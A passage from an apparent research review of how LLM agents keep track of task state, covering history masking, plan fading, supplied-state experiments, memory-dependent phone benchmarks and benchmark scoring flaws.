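| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 → $0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 → $0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 → $0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 → $0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 → $0.24 |

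Masking halved the cost in four of the five setups, and it significantly lowered the solve rate only for Gemini with reasoning. For Qwen3-Coder, the 95% confidence interval for the change in solve rate runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 4.4, so a large loss is unlikely. The test was weak for Qwen3-32B with reasoning because its median run lasted only 15 turns, which left little to mask.

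How far back a coding agent needs to see can depend on the program that runs it. Lindenbauer and colleagues also tried masking in another agent program, OpenHands, on 50 of the same issues. Performance fell sharply with a ten-turn window and matched performance with summaries only when they widened the window to 58 turns. They suspect the reason is that OpenHands keeps failed attempts with syntax errors in the history, while SWE-agent, their main program, drops them. Ten turns in OpenHands may then cover less actual work.

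### Why success can survive removal

An agent may need only the current observation to choose its next action. For example, if a failing test prints the faulty line and the expected value, the agent can fix the line without remembering how it found the test.

A coding agent that can no longer see a file's contents may also reopen the file, and the new reading may be better than the old one, which could predate the agent's own edits. Such rereading should add turns. Masking lengthened Qwen3-32B's runs by 13%, but Gemini without reasoning averaged 44 turns with masking and 50 when nothing was masked. Turn counts are only a rough check, because an agent can reread a file in place of another action, which leaves the count unchanged.

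Alternatively, the agent may never have used the removed material. Removing it then doesn't change the agent's performance, even on tasks that require it, which the agent was already doing badly. For example, an agent that ignores every announcement about locked files performs the same when the harness deletes the announcements.

Masking also lets agents carry state in the text they write. If an agent reads a file and then writes that the bug is in a certain function, that conclusion stays in the context after masking removes the file's contents. The SWE-bench results therefore show that most of these agents could do without old command output, but not that they could do without their history.

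### Removing web pages and screenshots

Web agents also manage with few past observations, at least on short tasks. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 330 office tasks, such as sorting a list or ordering an item, with a limit of 15 steps. Each model received the current page in a compact text format, plus zero, four or nine of the previous pages.

| Model | No past pages | 4 past pages | 9 past pages |
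|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 55.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 49.1% | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large reasoning budget | 45.5% | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small reasoning budget | 28.5% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 33.6% | 37.6% | 40.0% |

Four past pages helped in all nine setups, but usually by only 2 to 4 points, or roughly 8 to 13 tasks. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning kept about 95% of its success rate without any past pages. Gemini gained most when it had little room to reason. Agents with a history also tended to repeat their previous action less often, mainly when they reasoned little, which suggests that the past pages helped them recognize what they had already done. Showing only what had changed on each of the nine pages worked about as well as showing the pages in full and used about a third of the tokens.

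Longer tasks depend more on the history. *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 phone tasks with a limit of 150 steps. The agent sees only screenshots. Qwen3.7-Plus completed 49.3% of the tasks when its context held its two latest screenshots and all its earlier reasoning. It completed 43.3% with only the latest screenshot and 52.0% with the latest eight, and did no better with sixteen.

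Removing the earlier reasoning hurt performance more than removing a screenshot. With two screenshots but no past reasoning, the success rate fell to 41.7%. The average share of subtasks completed stayed at 80.4% on tasks that require a single operation, but fell from 69.8% to 57.1% on tasks that chain several operations. This is the pattern to expect if the written reasoning records facts that are no longer on the screen, because single-operation tasks involve few such facts.

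### A digit behind a small window

*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that an agent can rarely solve from one observation. A handwritten digit lies behind a gray cover, and the agent sees it through a square window that shows about 8% of the image. The agent can move the window up, down, left or right, and names the digit when it is ready. A harder version has two digits side by side. Most models recognized over 90% of single digits when they saw the whole image.

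In one condition, the context held every earlier glimpse. In two others, it held only the current glimpse and the agent's own notes. The notes were free-form in one of these and tied to coordinates in the other, where the agent had to update the coordinates after each move. Each cell gives accuracy for one digit, then for two.

| Model | All earlier glimpses | Free notes only | Notes with coordinates |
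|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65%, 22% | 54%, 6% | 57%, 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38%, 5% | 56%, 20% | 53%, 14% |
| Claude 5 Fable | 47%, 15% | 38%, 18% | 45%, 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high reasoning | 56%, 29% | 37%, 3% | 39%, 5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse without the earlier glimpses, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. The comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because the agents had to write down their thoughts only in the conditions with notes. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing may have helped more than losing the glimpses hurt.

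The notes were also a poor record of where the agent had been. In the two-digit task, Gemini 3.7 Flash moved back to places it had already seen on 45.1% of its moves with free notes and 13.6% with coordinates. But it never looked at one of the digits in 24 of 100 episodes with free notes and 23 with coordinates.

Toh and colleagues then took the glimpses from finished runs, had a program paste each one into its proper place, and showed the model the combined picture. For the runs with free notes, this raised Claude 5 Opus's score from 41% to 76% on one digit and from 13% to 67% on two. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 56% to 87% on one digit and from 20% to 35% on two. The glimpses were the same in both cases, so many of the agents' failures came from combining or remembering them, not from failing to look.

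### Replaying a run without its plan

*Plans Don't Persist* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) measured how removing a plan from the history changes the model's activations, whereas the tests so far measure what an agent does. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 70B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. Early in each run, the agent wrote out its complete plan in response to a message, and the plan then stayed in the context.

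In *replay pairing*, a program feeds the model the same sequence of actions and observations a second time but leaves out the request for a plan and the plan itself. It discards whatever the model writes during the replay, so the rest of the history stays identical. At each step, Mehta and Datta compared the activations at the last token of the prompt in the original run, *h*A, with those in the replay, *h*B, using the cosine distance

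*D* = 1 − (*h*A · *h*B) ÷ (‖*h*A‖ ‖*h*B‖).

The distance is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. Before the plan, it was practically zero, as expected for identical prompts. At the first action after the plan, it averaged 0.453 over 80 tasks. It fell 4.1-fold to 0.110 at the second action and was about 0.03 by the fifth. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

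The paper's first version concluded that agents do not carry plans forward as a persistent state and have to read them again from the context. The revised version, retitled *Plans Fade Fast*, withdraws this stronger claim. There are several other possible reasons for the drop:

- The plan makes the history longer, shifts the position of everything after it and changes the form of the conversation. At the first action, it is also the newest thing in the original run, so the distance could be large whatever the plan contains. Replacing the plan with filler of the same length, or with its own steps in scrambled order, would help separate these effects from the plan's content.
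- The replay includes the actions that the agent took while it could see the plan. As these accumulate, the replay reveals more and more of the plan. The distance could then shrink even if the original run still relied on the plan as much as before.
- The model in the replay never saw the plan at all. A test of persistence needs two runs that both read the plan, after which one of them loses it.

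Models that reason in writing are harder to test because they tend to restate the plan in their reasoning, which then carries over into the replay. The first version reported that removing old reasoning from the replay restored much of the distance in a reasoning model based on Llama. The revision drops that estimate because the figures came from separate runs with random variation. It also excludes the first version's results on a question-answering task because the program had accidentally left plan text in the replays. In an exploratory analysis of Qwen3-32B, the trend was the opposite of Llama's. The evidence for fading is therefore limited to Llama models in one simulated environment.

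Mehta and Datta also looked at whether the fading came before an agent strayed from its plan. A Claude model judged how well each action fitted the plan. In the first version of the analysis, the agent strayed in 31 of the 80 tasks. A probe trained to detect the fading signalled an average of 4.45 steps earlier, and its signal came first in 74% of these cases. But the distance fell steeply right after the plan in every type of task. A probe that signals soon after nearly every plan will do so before most later deviations, even if the two are unrelated. A useful warning would also have to be absent in the 49 tasks where the agent kept to its plan. The revision presents the analysis only as retrospective, drops the trained probe and uses a different threshold for straying.

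### Dropping old messages

In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta removed old messages while the agent was working. Llama 3.1 70B attempted 30 household tasks five times under each of four policies. One policy kept the full history, and the other three kept only the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the four latest messages, plus any text about the plan.

| What the context held | Successful runs out of 150 | Success rate |
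|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| Recent messages only | 33 | 22.0% |
| Recent messages and the plan | 31 | 20.7% |
| Recent messages and plan reminders when a probe detected fading | 37 | 24.7% |

Removing the old messages lowered performance by 34.7 points, and keeping the plan recovered none of that loss. A plan to find a mug, heat it and put it in a cabinet doesn't include which cupboards the agent has already searched or whether the mug is hot yet. Mehta and Datta conclude that a harness should preserve a broader account of the task, including the goal, constraints, important results and unfinished subgoals. In another test, repeatedly inserting the plan into the context did not help either.

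These agents' performance fell far more than that of the coding agents with masked observations, but they also kept much less of their history. Masking kept the ten latest observations and every earlier thought and action, while the four messages left to these agents cover only about two exchanges with the environment. A coding agent can also see the results of its earlier edits by opening a file, but an agent in the household simulation that forgets which cupboards it has searched has to search them again.

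### Exact state in small games

Testing the effect of supplying the state requires an environment where a program always has the correct state. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) introduces three such games. In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list by position, working from left to right. Suppose the list is 7, 3, 9, 4, 8, with positions counted from 0, and the target is 7, 9, 8. The agent first deletes the 3 at position 1, which moves the 4 from position 3 to position 2. An agent that still uses the old position deletes the 8 instead and cannot undo the mistake. In TreeWorld, the agent searches for a value by opening the nodes of a tree one at a time, and in GridWorld it walks to a goal while avoiding holes.

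The team gave the agent three kinds of help, separately and in combination: an exact description of the current state, a hint for the best next action, and the deletion of all earlier steps. They deleted the earlier steps only when the agent also had the state description, which contained everything needed for the best decision. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which reasoned briefly in writing before each action.

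The description of the state helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it has not explored, and made little difference in GridWorld. In ListWorld, deleting the history produced the largest gain. Models often did better with the correct list alone than with the list and a record of how it was produced.

Rakhsha and colleagues also compared model sizes, choosing harder games for larger models so that all started from similar success rates. Larger models gained more from the description of the state. Deleting the history helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. An ideal agent would do equally well without the history, because the exact state makes it redundant. The larger models must have used the history for something other than tracking the state, perhaps as examples of how to reason and act.

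More than 60% of individual actions could be correct even where almost every run failed. Supplying the state can therefore raise the success rate a lot by preventing one or two mistakes per run, especially in ListWorld, where a single mistake makes the run fail.

### State that is shown, told or enforced

In the LUMINA games, knowing the state usually makes the right action fairly obvious. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, separated knowing the state from acting on it. Their agent manages a purchasing project for a user. The agent's opening instructions list the project's steps and which must come before others. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and changes the prerequisites of some others.

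Some of the user's messages are traps that either ask for a step whose prerequisites are unfinished or mention a completed step again without ordering the agent to redo it. The agent carries out a step by writing a line with the step's code and the current work order's number, so a program can grade every turn by exact matching. An episode succeeds only if the agent performs every step it should and no others.

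The agent received the state in one of four ways:

- With the *transcript* alone, it had to work out the state from the conversation.
- With a *checklist*, it also saw the exact status of every step at each turn.
- With *directives*, a separate module identified the step the user meant and told the agent what to do, for example that the step was already done or that the agent should carry it out now.
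- With *enforcement*, the module gave the same directives and also refused any action that broke the rules.

The module that provided the directives and enforcement built its record from the same instructions the agent received. It marked a step as done only when a valid line for that step appeared. Each figure in the table covers 128 episodes.

| Model and length of plan | Transcript | Checklist | Directives | Enforcement |
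|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | 38% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | 50% | 59% | 87% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | 63% | 88% | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps | 25% | 32% | 68% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps | 32% | 36% | 75% | 97% |

Without reasoning, the models often failed even when they could see the exact state. In one episode, the user mentioned a finished step again, and Qwen3-235B replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", then repeated it. The models in Mouseli and Moayedi's study made a similar mistake when they moved files that a correct table listed as locked.

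The high scores for enforcement are not evidence that the agent tracks anything. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a program that attempts every request would succeed 99% of the time behind the same gate. Enforcement's lead over directives with Qwen3-235B also depends on the scoring rule, which counts a code quoted inside a refusal as an attempt to carry out the step. Under a more lenient rule, the lead was no longer statistically significant.

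Qwen3-235B did better with an unchecked status list that it wrote itself than with the exact checklist. It succeeded in 70% of the ten-step episodes and 79% of the fifteen-step ones with its own list, compared with 55% and 59% with the checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing the state affects behavior more strongly than reading it. Another possible reason is that the instructions for this version made the agent think about each step's status at every turn, which resembles written reasoning. The agent still repeated finished steps 21 to 27 times per 128 episodes.

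A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not need a supplied state. With reasoning, it succeeded in all 32 episodes from the transcript alone when the instructions said that each step should happen only once, but in only 16 without that sentence. Some failures that look like lost state may therefore come from an unclear rule. If the instructions don't forbid repeating a step, an agent may know that it has finished the step and still read the new request as an order to do it again.

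Directives and enforcement also depend on the module's accuracy. Corrupting its record with about 0.8 errors per episode cut success under enforcement from 98% to 72%, and 6.5 errors cut it to 6%. When another model reworded the user's requests, the module still identified the intended step correctly almost 98% of the time, but success with directives fell from 92% to 58%, since obeying one wrong instruction is enough to make an episode fail.

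Results on other benchmarks were mixed. In a simulation of airline customer service, enforcement raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, and showing it the state raised the rate to 52%. Qwen3.6-35B gained nothing from enforcement because it rarely tried to break the airline's rules. On PM-Bench, the agent has to recognize from free text when to carry out an earlier intention. Qwen3-235B scored 77% when shown the record and 70% to 72% with the two stronger methods. The module could keep the list of intentions correctly, but it often misjudged whether one was due.

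### Agents that maintain their own state

Outside such tests, nobody can give an agent the exact state, so some systems have a model keep an explicit record of it as it works. An early example is StateAct (Rozanov and Rei, 2024). Singh and colleagues describe it as keeping a structured text summary of the agent's state that records only one best guess, without any uncertainty.

Zhu and colleagues gave their phone agent a tracker that records the task's requirements, the progress on each subgoal and the state of execution. When the context held only the latest screenshot, the tracker raised Qwen3.7-Plus's success rate from 43.3% to 53.7%, which is higher than the agent achieved with sixteen screenshots and no tracker. The benefit shrank as the number of screenshots grew, which suggests that the tracker and the screenshots partly supplied the same information.

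However, the tracker also raised the score on single-operation tasks from 72.8% to 84.3%. These tasks need little memory of earlier events, so some of the benefit probably came from restating the requirements or from the extra computation. On tasks that span several applications, the tracker helped when the agent saw one or two screenshots but slightly hurt performance when it saw four or more. An agent that can already see much of the recent history may do worse if it also reads a summary that contains mistakes.

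Agent-BRACE, a system from Singh and colleagues, goes further and removes the history from both the belief model, which maintains the list of labelled claims, and the policy model, which acts on that list. Neither model can recompute the state from the full record, so anything an action needs from more than one observation ago has to be in the list.

Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the two models together on one kind of text adventure, then tested them on that kind and two others, with up to 100 steps per game. The policy model earned a reward for winning. The belief model also earned rewards for claims consistent with the observations and with the actual environment, as judged by another language model.

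| System | Average success, Qwen2.5-3B | Average success, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained model with the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with only "confirmed" and "unknown" as labels | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with a fixed belief model | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Agent-BRACE with a plain summary instead of the list | 39.4% | 45.3% |

These small models could therefore act on a carried state, and on average they did better than a model trained to use the full history. This depended on training, since with an untrained summary or a fixed belief model they did worse than the full-history model. Agent-BRACE with Qwen3-4B also did worse than the full-history model in the cooking game, which was not part of the training, succeeding 69.0% of the time compared with 75.5%.

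The confidence labels improved during a game but remained inaccurate. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and computed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps, which is still worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give. The conversion may explain part of the error, because it gave "unknown" a probability of about zero, as if the label meant the claim was almost certainly false.

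### What a gain from supplied state implies

To act correctly on past events, an agent has to work out the current state, see what it implies for the decision and then act accordingly. Supplying the state replaces only the first step. In Zhang and colleagues' ten-step plans, the checklist raised the success rate of Qwen3-235B without reasoning by 17 points. Telling the model what the state implied added 29 more, and blocking wrong actions another 14. Trouble working out the state therefore accounts for only a minority of the failures that these measures prevented. When the model used reasoning on fifteen-step plans, the checklist alone added 25 points and telling the model what the state implied added only 7, so working out the state was probably the main weakness there. When it used reasoning on ten-step plans, the checklist added nothing.

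If supplying the state produces only a small gain, the agent may already have known the state, or it may have been unable to use it. Qwen3.6-35B gained only 4 to 7 points from the checklist, although its scores from the transcript were the lowest in the study. Its large gains from directives suggest that it had difficulty using the state.

A large gain is easier to interpret, but it does not show how the agent went wrong. The agent may have missed an event, noticed it without working out the consequences, or worked out the right state earlier and failed to retrieve it. Supplying the state also shows the agent which facts matter and places them close to the point of decision. To separate the effect of the information from the effect of the reminder, an experimenter could supply the state as it was several events ago, in the same format and place. If the agent did nearly as well with this outdated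 version on decisions that the later events had changed, the gain did not come from knowing the current state.

Supplying the state also cannot show whether an agent normally carries its state forward or recomputes it, because a correct account could help either kind of agent. Rerunning the model with text removed from the prompt cannot show this either, because the model then computes all its activations without the missing event. A more direct test would be to run the model on an event and some later text, then delete only the cached activations for the event. If the model still acted correctly on the event, the activations for the later text must have carried the information forward.

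## How far agent benchmarks can be passed without tracking state

An agent's score on a benchmark is usually the share of tasks it completes. A snapshot policy, which uses only the task and the current observation, can complete a task that takes dozens of actions if every observation along the way shows what to do next. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily show that the agent keeps track of a changing situation.

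Suppose a phone agent has to move report.pdf from the Downloads folder to the Archive folder. A snapshot policy needs only four rules:

- On the home screen, open Downloads.
- If Downloads is open and lists report.pdf, select the file and tap "Move".
- If the phone asks for a destination, choose Archive and confirm.
- If Downloads is open and doesn't list report.pdf, declare the task finished.

This policy has no memory, but it still works if an interruption sends it back to the home screen after it has moved the file. It opens Downloads again, doesn't find the file and stops. It fails only in unusual cases, such as when someone else has deleted the file.

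### Routes to snapshot success

Folder listings, shopping carts and half-completed forms all show what an agent has already done, so the agent doesn't need to remember it. *MementoGUI* (2026) gives a rough idea of how well models can do from the current screen alone. Four open models given no history matched the reference action on 36% to 55% of steps in GUI-Odyssey, a set of recorded phone tasks, but got at most 1.3% of whole tasks right. The low whole-task score does not prove that the tasks need memory, because a model that gets 55% of actions right and makes its errors independently would complete a seven-step task only about 1.5% of the time.

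The instruction also names the file and both folders, so the agent can read its next target in the task text at every step. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *MemGUI-Bench* that phone benchmarks tend to put the key information in the instruction or require only a vague awareness of earlier steps. *MemU-Bench* (2026) uses deliberately vague instructions so that the agent can't get all the details it needs from them. The agent first condenses a long record of phone use into a memory, and later has to find the missing details in that memory.

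An agent may also be able to pass a benchmark by rereading its sources instead of tracking state. *MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests memory and state tracking in a simulated software company, where the agent answers a series of questions about chat messages, tickets and code that it can reopen at any time. GPT-5 answered about 60% of the questions correctly, with or without either of two added memory systems. About a fifth of its tool calls repeated an earlier lookup. In one run, it fetched the unread messages at its 11th call and again at its 23rd. Rereading is often sensible, but when an agent can reread everything, a correct answer doesn't show that it kept track of anything.

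Some benchmarks check only the final state. If the task is to move a file, an agent that moves it, forgets having done so, moves it back and then moves it again gets full marks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a final state can look correct even though the agent broke a constraint on the way. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of reported successes reached the correct end state but violated the required procedure. An agent can violate a procedure without losing track of the state, but end-state scoring hides both problems. The survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) notes that when an agent fails, the final outcome may not reveal whether it failed to form a memory, to retrieve it or to choose the right action.

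### Scoring errors and leaked answers

Snapshot success is real success because the file does end up in Archive, so it differs from the problems that most benchmark audits look for.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish outcome validity from task validity. A benchmark has outcome validity if a pass means the agent completed the task. It has task validity if an agent can complete the task only by having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because some requests are impossible and the right outcome for those is to change nothing.

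Snapshot success doesn't affect outcome validity. Whether it affects task validity depends on what the score is supposed to show. It is not a flaw if the score is meant to show that an agent can carry out ordinary phone tasks, but a task that a snapshot policy can complete is invalid as a test of whether the agent tracks state.

Scoring errors can also make agents look worse than they are. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases the agent had succeeded, and in the rest the task was broken. The sample contained only recorded failures, so it can't be used to estimate how many passes were undeserved. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) looks for tasks that leave out information the agent needs to pass. Snapshot success involves the reverse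 problem, in which the current view and the task text give the agent everything it needs.

Leaked answers are a separate problem. Dong and colleagues describe how benchmark material can enter a model's training data or an agent with web access can find it during a run. Changing the file and folder names in each run would make a memorized solution fail, but not a snapshot policy, which reads the names from the instruction and the screen.

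### How many phone tasks need memory

Liu, Zhao and colleagues classified phone tasks by whether they need memory. They call a task *memory-intensive* if the agent must extract, retain and later accurately recall specific information, such as a verification code or a price to compare with one in another app. Tasks that need only a general awareness of what has already happened do not count.

By this rule, only 6 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a widely used phone benchmark, are memory-intensive (5.2%), compared with 115 of the 128 in MemGUI-Bench (89.8%). An agent that failed every memory-intensive task but completed all the others would score 94.8% on AndroidWorld and 10.2% on MemGUI-Bench. AndroidWorld's low share is not unusual. The paper's summary gives a range of 5.2% to 11.8% for existing benchmarks, although its full comparison also lists three with no memory-intensive tasks and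 one, AndroidLab, with 45 of 138 (32.6%).

The 94.8% is the most that an agent with no memory for specific facts could score. A snapshot policy might score lower, because some of the other 110 tasks may require the agent to know which steps it has finished. A memory-intensive task doesn't necessarily involve a changing state. For example, a price read in one app usually stays the same while the agent opens another, so the agent has to remember the price but not update it.

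Agents did much worse on MemGUI-Bench than on AndroidWorld. Agent-S2 fell from 54.3% to 27.3%, UI-Venus-7B from 49.1% to 5.5%, and GUI-Owl-7B from 66.4% to 6.2%. Memory is not the only difference between the benchmarks. MemGUI-Bench tasks take an average of 36 steps even when a person does them efficiently, and 78% of them involve carrying information between apps.

Comparing tasks within MemGUI-Bench avoids some of these differences. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report the ratio of each agent's success rate on memory-intensive tasks to its success rate on the 13 standard ones. Together with the overall scores, these ratios imply that UI-Venus-7B completed 5 of the 13 standard tasks but only 2 of the 115 memory-intensive ones, while Agent-S2 completed 7 standard tasks and 28 memory-intensive ones. The gap in success rate is large for both agents, but there are only 13 standard tasks, and the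 tasks in the two groups may also differ in length.

The team then removed parts of the agents' memory and tested them on 40 of the tasks.

| Agent | What the team changed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | Removed its running summary of the task | 32.5% | 2.5% |
| M3A | Added the full conversation | 32.5% | 52.5% |
| Agent-S2 | Removed its memory within and between runs | 27.5% | 5.0% |
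| GUI-Owl-7B | Removed its record of actions and thoughts | 7.5% | 7.5% |

M3A completed 13 tasks with its summary and one without it, so its successes depended on the summary. But the summary records both the facts the agent found and the actions it took, so without it the agent may have forgotten a price or failed to notice that it had already searched for the product. GUI-Owl-7B completed three tasks, all classed as easy, with or without its record of past steps, so the record apparently contributed nothing to its success rate. These agents are also far from the current frontier. M3A and Agent-S2 ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning switched off, and the GUI-Owl model has 7 billion parameters.

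These ablations show that memory matters on tasks chosen to require it. Running the same ablations on AndroidWorld would directly measure how many of its tasks agents can pass without memory.

### Identical screens with different outcomes

In a stricter design, the current screen is never enough to determine the answer. Liu, Jin and colleagues used this design in StateAliasBench, the benchmark of aliased histories mentioned earlier. It tests *world models* rather than agents. A world model receives a screen and a proposed action and predicts the next screen, so that an agent can compare actions before choosing one. An agent that doesn't know whether a file has moved can open the folder and check, but a world model has to predict from what it receives.

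The benchmark has 800 *strict pairs*, built from 25 templates in real Android apps. The two histories in a pair end with the same screen and the same proposed action, but the action leads to different results. There are 200 pairs for each of four kinds of hidden state:

- **Files.** One history completes a copy, move or deletion and the other cancels it. Both then arrive at the same screen, and a search or an opened folder reveals whether the file is there.
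- **Clipboard.** The histories copy different text and reach the same blank editor, where the action is to paste.
- **Ordered lists.** The histories add the same songs to a queue or playlist in different orders, and the action opens the list.
- **Timers.** The histories leave a timer with different amounts of time to run, or leave it running in one case and paused in the other. After the same wait, it may have gone off in only one of them.

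Liu, Jin and colleagues checked that each world model's complete input, including any text that accompanied the screen, was identical within every pair. They also replayed one pair from each template three times, and all 150 runs produced the expected results.

The main score, PairCorrect, counts a pair as correct only if the model predicts both outcomes correctly. A model that ignored the history and always predicted that a moved file would appear in its new folder could be right in half of the individual cases, but its PairCorrect score would be zero.

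The team tested three world models, each with 8 billion parameters. Two generate the next screen as HTML, and the third describes it in text. The team kept the models fixed and varied the information they received. The first three columns of figures in the table give PairCorrect. The last column gives the share of pairs for which the recovered state was exactly right in both histories, before the world model used it.

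| Information added to the current screen and action | Code2World | gWorld | MobileWorld-TEXT | Both states right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | |
| Raw history | 15.6% | 15.3% | 5.0% | |
| State that a general model read from the full history | 12.6% | 20.4% | 17.5% | 17.8% |
| State that the same model read from one of four agent memories | 20.1–35.4% | 24.0–37.4% | 19.4–31.3% | 12.5–27.0% |
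| State from a model trained to recover it (the better of two) | 77.4% | 76.1% | 59.6% | 84.9% |
| Correct state (the "oracle") | 86.5% | 89.3% | 70.0% | 100% |

The zeros in the first row follow from the design, because no single prediction can match both outcomes. They confirm that the pairs work as intended, but they do not measure how often the missing information matters in ordinary use.

Raw history helped only a little, perhaps because these world models learned to make predictions from a single screen. With raw history, Code2World got 51% of the clipboard pairs and 11.5% of the file pairs right, but none of the list or timer pairs. In the clipboard task, the answer is the last text copied in the history, so a model only has to find that text. The list task requires using several events in the right order, and the timer task requires a calculation.

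Agent memories usually worked better than the raw history or a state read from the full history. These memories come from systems that summarize past steps to help an agent decide what to do next. Even the best one gave the right state in both histories for only 27% of pairs. (A prediction can be right even if the recovered state is partly wrong, because the next screen may depend on only one part of it.)

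Training made the largest difference. Given the same histories and questions, a model with 2 billion parameters recovered both states in 15.1% of pairs before training and 84.9% afterwards, so the histories contained information that the untrained model had failed to extract. The 2,538 training examples covered the same four kinds of state as the test, which probably made the test easier. In a small check on ten other kinds, including microphone permission and the default app for images, the trained model recovered both states in nine of them.

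Even when given the correct state, the world models failed on 11% to 30% of pairs. When the team swapped the states of the two histories in a pair, the predictions matched the swapped states as accurately as they had matched the correct ones. The models therefore used the state they were given, and the remaining errors arose when they generated a screen from it.

### Assigning each outcome to the right object

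An agent can have every relevant event in memory and still infer the wrong state. To test this, Liu, Jin and colleagues built histories about a target file and a distractor file. In one history, the agent completed an operation on the target and cancelled it on the distractor. In the other, the outcomes were reversed. Both histories contained the same types of action and equal numbers of completed and cancelled operations, so a reader had to connect each outcome to the right file.

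The general model reported the same state for the target in both histories in 50 to 59 of 100 pairs, depending on whether it read the full history or one of three agent memories. It got both states right in at most 2 pairs.

The team also looked at histories in which the final memory explicitly recorded what had happened to both files. The model still got the target's state wrong in 81 of 105 such histories with one memory system and in 42 of 51 with another. In one example, the agent had cancelled the copy of the target and successfully copied the distractor. The memory recorded both facts, but the model wrongly reported that the target was missing from its original folder and present in the new one.

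The state in that example has two yes-or-no values, so random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. The model got both right in 24 of the 105 cases, which is no better than guessing. CodeLlama's rule for removed objects failed similarly, because it applied a removal to an object regardless of which box the text had named. The 24-of-105 result comes from one reader model with 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might interpret the same memories correctly.

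### A small gain on ordinary tasks

Liu, Jin and colleagues also gave the recovered state to a world model that advised agents on AndroidWorld. GPT-5.4 completed 56.0% of the tasks alone, 58.6% with the ordinary world model and an average of 60.6% when the world model also received the state. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 41.4%, 44.8% and 47.4%.

In one run, Qwen had to delete a file called q2a8_banana.mp3 but deleted q2a8_fancy_banana.mp3 instead. With the ordinary world model, Qwen later declared the task complete while q2a8_banana.mp3 was still there. When the world model had the recovered state, it predicted that a search would still find the file, and Qwen then deleted it.

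With the state, the agent completed about two or three more of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks. The gain may be small because few of these tasks depend on hidden state, or because the world model only helps to choose between actions that the agent has already proposed.

### What agents learn from recorded runs

Benchmarks can also reward habits tied to a particular interface. Developers often train agents on *trajectories*, recordings of a stronger model performing tasks, and then test them in the same environments. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, asked whether this training teaches what the actions do or only how to reproduce familiar commands. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.)

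One study renamed the actions in 16 environments without changing the tasks, the effects of the actions or the descriptions of what each one does. One version used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other used meaningless symbols. An agent that chooses actions by their described function should still be able to use the new names.

AgentLM-14B, which had trained on recordings from the same benchmark, scored 61.2 in the WebShop online store with the original command names, but 4.4 and 3.1 with two sets of new names. GPT-3.5, without this training, scored 46.0 with the original names and 56.4 and 50.5 with the new ones. Trained agents often kept using the old commands even after error messages listed the valid ones.

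Gu and colleagues also trained newer models themselves, on recordings from a second benchmark. The table gives Qwen3-14B's scores with the original names, then with the two sets of new names.

| Environment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 9.6 (9.4, 9.7) | 88.9 (84.0, 81.8) |
| SciWorld, simulated science experiments | 54.6 (51.2, 50.3) | 81.2 (65.5, 54.5) |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 50.5 (49.0, 45.0) | 55.0 (44.0, 36.0) |

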